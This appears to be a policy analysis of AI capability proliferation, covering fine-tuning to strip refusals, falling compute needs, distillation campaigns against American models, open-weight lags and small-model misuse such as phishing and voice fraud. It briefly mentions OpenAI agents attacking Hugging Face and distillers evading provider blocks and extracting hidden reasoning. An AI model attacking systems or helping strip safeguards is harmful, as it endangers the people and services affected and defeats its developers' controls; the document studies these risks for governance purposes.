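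The cybersecurity training barely improved the model. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking exercises, but its score on a separate professional-level set rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps together, it scored 0% unless it got hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early, which are general weaknesses that OpenAI had already trained it extensively to overcome.

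A hardware regime could also stop an attempt on this scale much more easily. At $4 an hour, a million dollars pays for 250,000 hours on an H100, or about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of its rated speed. That is more than three times the draft treaty's fine-tuning limit, and sixteen chips would need almost two years to perform that much computation. The million dollars was an assumed budget, and the actual training may have used less. The compute thresholds in existing law, which rely on developers' own figures, are a weaker barrier, and Ansari lists fine-tuning as one way around them.

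### Does fine-tuning only bring out what is already there?

Some researchers think fine-tuning mostly gives access to abilities a model acquired in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who in 2023 described fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" on top of what the model can already do. If so, retraining a copy for harm shouldn't make it much more dangerous than the original. The cybersecurity result for gpt-oss fits that view well.

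The models in the filtering experiments had seen little or nothing of the filtered subject, but fine-tuning still taught it to them, and it brought the protein models almost to the level of an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning can evidently add facts and patterns when the attacker has text that contains them. Making a model better at long, complicated tasks is harder, because it takes many good examples or a reliable way to score the model's attempts, and usually much more computation.

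Someone with unusual data might retrain a model for harm more effectively than OpenAI did. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cite evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. They have in mind governments with classified material, such as undisclosed software flaws or data on dangerous pathogens. They also say the size of the gain is very hard to estimate, because outsiders can't test it. Wallace and colleagues concede that their data was relatively small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, so they may have underestimated what an attacker with better data could do.

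The objection that fine-tuning adds little capability is less reassuring for a stolen leading model than it was for gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI could barely improve gpt-oss at hacking because the model lacked the underlying skill, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later had it. If a model can already do the harmful task, a thief only needs to remove its refusals, which is the cheapest part of retraining.

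## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

People who can't steal a model can get one with roughly the same abilities by waiting. Developers keep improving their model designs, training methods and data, so a new model can match an older one with much less training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, and the width of that range matters a great deal to anyone setting a compute threshold.

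### What the yearly factor means

Suppose the first model with some capability took C0 FLOP to train, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, matching that model takes

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. For a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, this gives the following.

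| Yearly factor (g) | Halving time | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 16x | 3.0 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 20x | 2.8 months | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 60x | 2.0 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching it two years later still takes slightly more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, matching the model takes 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. At a factor of 60, it takes just under 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still above the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring under that treaty would begin.

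### Catching up is different from moving ahead

Catch-up efficiency is the rate of decline in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. In principle, it is fairly easy to measure, because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of each model's training compute.

Efficiency at the frontier is the extent to which better methods improve the most capable models. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how much compute a developer with last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody carries out that training run, so researchers usually train smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate.

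Catching up may well be faster, because a developer who is behind already knows that the goal is achievable and may have read how the leader got there. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets everyone get more from the compute they have. In the paper's example, the biggest investor is the first to reach a capability. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, but by then the biggest investor has moved well beyond it.

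Catch-up matters more for proliferation because the old capability is no less dangerous in someone else's hands when the leader has a new advantage. Barnett describes two consequences for a regime based on compute. First, authorities have to lower the training threshold as dangerous models become possible below it. Second, such models eventually need so little compute that people can train them on small clusters nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, controlling compute would probably be hopeless.

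### About 3x a year, from text prediction

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models released between 2012 and 2023, though only about 231 were documented well enough to use. The results measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection long used for testing.

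They started from a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become. N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from results. N and D are then replaced by "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date. A model from 2022 might perform as if it had several times the weights and data of an equally large model from 2019. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective N and effective D.

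Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of slightly under 3 each year. They tried around 90 versions of the statistical model and chose the one that best predicted results they had held back. They also found that greater compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

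This estimate is now mainly historical because it covers only pre-training and its data ends before developers began training models to reason at length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x a year, but that range also comes from a 2024 study.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies another weakness in the method, which is that it assumes all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. If the developers with the best techniques also use the most compute, the method counts some of the gains from those techniques as gains from compute, and the estimate is too low. If those developers use less compute than others, the estimate is too high.

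Anson Ho, the study's first author, discussed this objection in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. He called it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" because the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. His post also gives the original estimate a much wider confidence interval, 1.5x to 64x a year, based on updated data.

### About 6x a year, from combined benchmarks

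People worry about what models can do, which is only loosely related to how well they predict Wikipedia articles. Benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, measure this more directly, but each covers only a short stretch of progress because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They put all the models and benchmarks on one scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

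score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

They then assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F, so that C = k ln F + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

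Estimating k required models that differed in size but shared the same methods and data. Enough information was available for three generations of Meta's Llama models, whose average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. These figures imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The whole result depends on k, which is estimated from just twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone would give 4x a year and using Llama 3.1 alone would give 20x, and the uncertainty across the three generations ranges from 1x to 50x. Estimating k from every model with known training compute lowers the result to 2.7x. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date raises it to 20x.

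The 6x figure is also closer to frontier efficiency than to catch-up, because it is based on the most capable models and leaves out distilled ones. As a check, Ho, Denain and colleagues measured catch-up directly by dividing capability into narrow bands and tracking the least compute used to reach each one. The median fall was about 10x a year, but the bands ranged from 2x to 400x, and the researchers trusted this method less.

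Comparing models from different companies can overstate how fast compute needs fall. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. More likely than not, the two companies were using methods of different quality at the same time. If the gap came from a month of progress, the same rate over a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

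### About 3x a year, from prices

Companies rarely disclose their training compute, but they publish prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 onward. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used, so that a reasoning model with cheap tokens but very long answers would not appear cheaper to run than it was.

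Among models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year. Some of that came from cheaper chips and some from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for close to the cost of running them. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the cost still fell by about 3x a year.

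This matches the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, but the match is partly coincidental, because prices reflect the cost of inference rather than training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, attributes most of the fall in prices to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers can distil better small models from them, and small models are cheap to run.

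The figure is hard to convert to training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a model's inference compute grows with the square root of its training compute. Under that rule, a threefold saving in inference would correspond to a ninefold saving in training. But developers often train small models on far more text than the rule assumes, which offsets some of the training saving. The price data is therefore weak evidence against a catch-up rate well above 3x.

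### From 16x to 60x a year, from the cheapest model at each level

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the first author of the draft treaty, made the fastest estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He wanted to measure catch-up specifically, including gains from distillation and post-training.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For scores at five-point intervals, he found the models that had reached each score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The slope of each line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that level of capability. Most of the data is from 2023 to 2025.

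The two headline figures are different averages of the same slopes. The median is 16x a year, while an average weighted by how much Scher trusted each slope is 57x, which he rounds to 60x. The weighted average is higher because a few slopes are extremely steep, including one that implies 30,000x a year. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2x and 200x.

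As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, performed better and took only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That elevenfold reduction is equivalent to almost 50x a year.

However, the newer model is a reasoning model, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests. Scher estimated that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. This higher running cost offset part of the saving in training.

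### Is the fast estimate too fast?

Critics questioned whether the newer models were as good as their scores suggested. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data. Either would make a new model that needs less compute look equal to an older one that was more useful in practice. Scher accepted both points as important limitations.

Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this kind of tuning by comparing benchmarks whose results leading companies publicise with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models did slightly better on the publicised benchmarks, by the equivalent of two or three months of frontier progress, but the difference could have been chance. That is mildly reassuring, but the test covers AI models in general, and cheap models built to imitate expensive ones may be tuned more heavily.

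A second objection was that a few inefficiently trained models could be inflating the result. If the first model to reach some score used far more compute than necessary, the next efficient model makes progress look very fast. One critic suspected Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16x, the weighted average fell to 44x, and the critic withdrew that claim.

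The critic still considered the method unreliable, because removing two models had changed the average noticeably and the slopes differed widely. With less certain compute estimates included, one slope reached 10^16 a year. Scher replied that he didn't trust the exact number either, but that most of the slopes were well above 3x, so 3x was probably too low. The critic agreed with him on that point.

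The disagreement over reasoning models is harder to settle. The critic argued that training compute used to be a good measure of the total cost of a capability, but reasoning models move some of that cost to inference. Scher answered that inference is usually cheap compared with what a malicious user could afford. He cited research in which AI models exploited software flaws for about $24 per success. The critic thought inference costs matter for the most valuable work models can currently do.

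If the harm that proliferation might enable needs large-scale inference, the training figures overstate how much easier catching up has become.

### A forecast that has come due

The exchange produced two forecasts about the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025 after using an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train it. It scored 65.9 on the index, and no model had reached that level with less compute. Both forecasts addressed how little compute anyone would need by 29 September 2026 to train a model that scored 65.

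Scher's central forecast was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the original. The critic expected about 3 × 10^23, a saving of almost 13x, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, sixteen H100s could finish training in seven months instead of seven and a half years. The critic added that benchmark scores would probably exaggerate the saving, so efficiency in a stricter sense would probably improve by less than 13x.

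The forecasts were so close that a result between them would barely distinguish the two views. They would be more useful for testing the older estimate that the compute needed falls 3x a year. At that rate, the cheapest matching model would have needed about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is outside the critic's range.

The date has passed, but nobody seems to have published a check of either forecast. A check would require reliable compute estimates for the small models released during the year and scores comparable with those from 2025. Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change over time, which could make old and new scores hard to compare.

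### How much of the gain is better data?

Researchers usually call these savings "algorithmic progress", but in his post for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that they come from a steady supply of clever new training methods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the second should be about a million times as efficient as the first. Ho thinks their designs are too similar for that to be plausible.

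Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the improvement came from data instead. Early developers trained models on web pages with little filtering. Developers now select text much more carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate material for particular tasks. Millidge recognizes some real advances in method, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but points out that this also depends on good problems.

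*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a blog post, describes an experiment meant to separate the effects of model changes and data changes. The model changes were those between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a much later open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to recent collections such as UltraFineWeb, which are far larger and contain text that a trained filter selected as likely to improve a model. The simplest reading of the result is that better data produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, although the post calls that reading naive.

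In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than 10x.

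Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attributed most of the rest to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and to a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes seem to grow with the scale of training. Earlier research suggested that choosing better data had contributed no more than 3x, but the team considered that figure too uncertain to include in its total.

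These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Better training data does little to help a model predict a fixed set of Wikipedia articles, so it can't explain much of the 3x estimate from 2024. It can raise scores on science or programming tests much more, so it is a better explanation for the faster estimates, which all come from benchmarks.

Distillation adds to this fall, partly because of how researchers count compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency excludes the compute used to train the original. Excluding it would be misleading in a study of the frontier but is reasonable in a study of catch-up, because the stronger model already exists and the follower doesn't have to train it.

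Still, Ho isn't sure that data explains everything, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

The source of a gain affects who can benefit from it. Anyone can download a well-filtered public dataset and get better results without understanding how its makers chose the text. Leading companies also spend billions of dollars on private data, which followers can't use unless it leaks or someone extracts it through the companies' models.

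### Which figure to use

Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year once all training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his answer might change from one day to the next. The main reason to go above the older estimate of 3x is that it leaves out everything developers do after pre-training. On some science and mathematics tests, for example, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training compute.

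Other comparisons point to slower progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. The sceptical essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73.

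The essay's breakdown of that 600-fold saving is 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8x from better data. Only the learning methods and data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7x a year. The breakdown is a guess, though, and GPT-2 is so small that it may be a poor guide to current models.

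A catch-up rate of around 10x a year is a sensible working figure, with 3x as a slow case and 60x as a fast one. The 3x figure is probably too low for current models, and the 60x figure depends heavily on how Scher weighted his slopes. None of these studies measured dangerous abilities directly. The compute needed to match a model's skill at hacking or biology could fall faster or slower than the compute needed to match its average score, especially if the follower has unusually good data on that subject.

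## How do capabilities spread when nothing is stolen?

Developers who catch up with a leading model rarely do it alone. Without breaking into any computers, they read published papers, hire people who have done the work before, download weights that other companies have released, and train on the outputs of stronger models.

### Papers, people and open weights

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close behind them. One way is to reconstruct a method from what the leader has made public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with about a tenth of the compute in Epoch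 AI's speculative estimate for o1.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. This is legal as long as they leave the documents behind. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Chip controls can't do much about either case.

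A follower that knows the method still has to find out which details matter and then complete a training run, which might take three months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that copying hasn't removed their need to do research.

Open-weight releases spare users both the research and the training. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists 18 major releases between February 2023 and August 2026, most of the recent ones from Chinese companies. Few developers release everything. None of the 16 notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the full recipe for the training data. Without it, building a similar model from scratch is harder, but anyone can still run and retrain the model they downloaded.

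The supply of open weights depends on a handful of companies, which sometimes change their release policies. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek-R1 came out, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving the other way. A government could try to influence these decisions, but it would be using ordinary company regulation rather than a physical control.

### How distillation works

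Distillation starts with a student, a model the developer has already pre-trained or downloaded. The developer collects questions in subjects where the student is weak and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher answers in text, preferably with the reasoning written out. The developer checks the answers, for example by running the programs or checking the sums, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

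In that last step, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. If x is the question and y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the answer, training reduces

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. This is the same measure of error that developers use in pre-training, but the text comes from a better model. Distillation in the strict sense uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the one it chose. Companies seldom let customers see all of those, so followers mostly work from the text.

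The student never needs the teacher's weights, and the two models can differ in size and design. Training adjusts the student's own weights until its answers resemble the teacher's, however it arrives at them. Securing a model's weights therefore does nothing to stop paying customers from distilling it. The teacher also runs on its owner's chips, so its part of the computing looks like normal business to someone monitoring the data centre.

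Training the student takes a small share of the compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. A student that uses 32 billion weights per token would need 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP to train on them. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, could do this in about 13 hours. MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. Training the same student on all of them would take 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or two weeks on sixteen chips, and would still be below the treaty's limit for fine-tuning.

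DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a set of easier mathematics problems (MATH) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
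| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so the largest student needs about a twentieth of the memory, yet it came fairly close to R1's performance. The smallest student did much worse on the harder tests.

These tests are narrow, and the saving across a model's whole range of abilities is probably smaller. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not by the factor of ten that would close the gap with the leaders. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts. Reasoning well in many settings also seems to require reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, and training on a teacher model's answers can't fully replace this.

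### The American advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

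The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they complain that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and got around bans on users in China. The companies allegedly did this through resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. They also got models to output reasoning that the provider meant to hide.

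The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in early June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot put Fable 5's answers to use within two months of its release.

The agencies also say that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, which is harder to establish. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a few billion tokens is little next to the trillions used in pre-training, and the amount of data taken isn't enough to determine how much of a model's ability came from it. It is also puzzling that the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Both came out months after the original R1 and V3, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies have better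 grounds for calling DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for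 comment. It also notes that the agencies were cautious about the state's role, writing only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. The altered answers may not fool distillers for long, since NSA, CISA and FBI say distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

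### How far behind are the followers?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a public closed model first scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

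Other general measures give similar results. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the best models, according to Lawfare.

The lag is somewhat longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI later tested models on breaking into simulated computer networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three new networks, Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which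 Anthropic had released about five months before Kimi's weights came out. Neither model completed the hardest network.

| What the researchers compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, best open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General benchmarks, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Combined index, average (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
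| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity tests (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

The last row is for a much cheaper machine. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still the most recent figure for consumer hardware, because Epoch AI's later estimates cover open-weight models of any size. The lag may have grown or shrunk since then.

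The best open-weight models are far too big for that card, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. Ergo has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Someone with sixteen hidden H100s could run a model that size and be three to seven months behind the frontier, while someone with a gaming computer would be perhaps a year behind.

### Why the practical lag may be longer

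Tuning for popular benchmarks can make followers look closer than they are, just as it can exaggerate efficiency gains. Private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, offer one way to check for this. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The comparison used only about 110 data points, so the exact difference is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to be tuned for benchmarks, so the lag for models that run on a gaming card may also be longer in practice.

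Benchmarks can also miss what makes a model useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI. They write that DeepSeek-R1 caused a sensation in January 2025 but that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. This suggests that open models' lag in practical usefulness was once much longer than their scores indicated and has since shrunk.

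All these figures start from the day a closed model became public. Raschka points out that a company may have reached the same score earlier with a private model. A government could therefore have more warning than the figures suggest if companies told it about their unreleased models.

The AISI results are probably the best guide to dangerous abilities because they come from new tests that closely resemble a real attack. They suggest a lag of about five months. Allowing for the private benchmarks, a practical lag of five to ten months seems reasonable for the best open-weight models.

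### What small models can already do

Many harms don't require a model near the frontier. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the hardware needed for four kinds of campaign, each based on a real case. All four used language models of 2 to 30 billion weights or small image and voice models.

- **Spear-phishing**, or fraudulent emails written for a particular person. Criminals took more than $46 million from the company Ubiquiti in 2015 by impersonating employees. The simulated version sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees.
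- **Fake nude images** for blackmail, based on the DeepNude program of 2019. The simulation generates about 100,000 pictures.
- **Voice cloning** for telephone fraud, in which the system must understand the victim and reply in a familiar voice within a second or two.
- **A network of fake accounts**, based on one that posted about 65,000 divisive tweets around the Brexit referendum.

Puri ran sample tasks on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and measured the calculations and memory traffic they needed. Puri then varied each campaign's size and length across thousands of simulations and widened the resulting range of estimates tenfold in both directions. A single V100 could handle most of the range for every campaign, and so could an M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

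A quick calculation supports this for the fake accounts. At Puri's highest settings, 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. Over fifteen days that is about eight tokens per second, which a good laptop can produce with a small model. A sixteen-chip cluster running forty copies of a much larger model could write all the posts in under two hours.

The argument is weaker on whether the campaigns would work. Puri cites experiments in which models with 7 billion weights changed people's political views more than a human control group did. In others, people recognised fake faces only about 60% of the time. But nobody ran the four campaigns, and Puri concedes that models this small may not yet be good enough for all of them. It is also doubtful that the Brexit accounts influenced the vote, so matching their output is a poor measure of harm. The blackmail and fraud cases are more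 convincing because criminals already do both.

Puri concludes that governments need other defences against small models, such as better detection of fakes and tests of what models of any size can do. Lowering the compute thresholds would catch too much ordinary work. For example, predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, at least as much as the fake accounts would need. Puri also says that every ordinary workload in the study needs more compute than every campaign, but the paper's figure for a day of call-centre transcription is far below what the fake accounts would need.

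A breach-resistant regime of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would not stop these campaigns and isn't meant to, since it would target models that can do far more damage.

### What happens if the frontier stops moving?

Followers depend heavily on the leaders' progress. Of the ways to keep up that Epoch AI examined, only original research gives a company with little compute a chance of overtaking the leaders. Copying their methods and distilling their models mainly help it catch up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly describes distillation as helping China to remain a "faster follower" (CNAS 2026). If nobody trained larger models, distillers would have no stronger models to learn from. They could keep getting closer to the existing ones, but with smaller and smaller gains.

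Problems with checkable answers are an important exception. A model can attempt a mathematics or programming problem many times, and its developer can train it on the attempts that succeed. This doesn't require a stronger model to learn from, so abilities on such problems could keep improving after the largest training runs had stopped, as far as the remaining compute allowed.

A ban on large training runs would hold back followers as well as leaders. The lags of three to seven months come from a period when Chinese companies could train models as large as their chips allowed. Under the draft treaty, a company that was six months behind when the ban began couldn't lawfully train a model to match the leaders until better methods brought the compute needed below the limit.

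It could still improve existing open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 uses as many weights per token as the student in the earlier calculation, so the computation for training it on 100 billion tokens of a better model's answers would also take two weeks on sixteen H100s. The main obstacle would be memory. LoRA avoids that problem, and although it may not be able to store everything in that much text, it might be enough to pass on a particular skill.

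Companies could prevent this by withdrawing their strongest models or selling access only to vetted customers. That would work best for models no outsider had used, because nobody would have collected their answers yet. But it would depend on passwords, account checks and honest staff, which a breach-resistant regime is meant to avoid relying on.

Whatever developers have already released would stay in circulation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) predicted that any frontier capability would probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. A ban could slow this for the newest closed models, but it would come too late for the hacking skills that AISI measured in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download.

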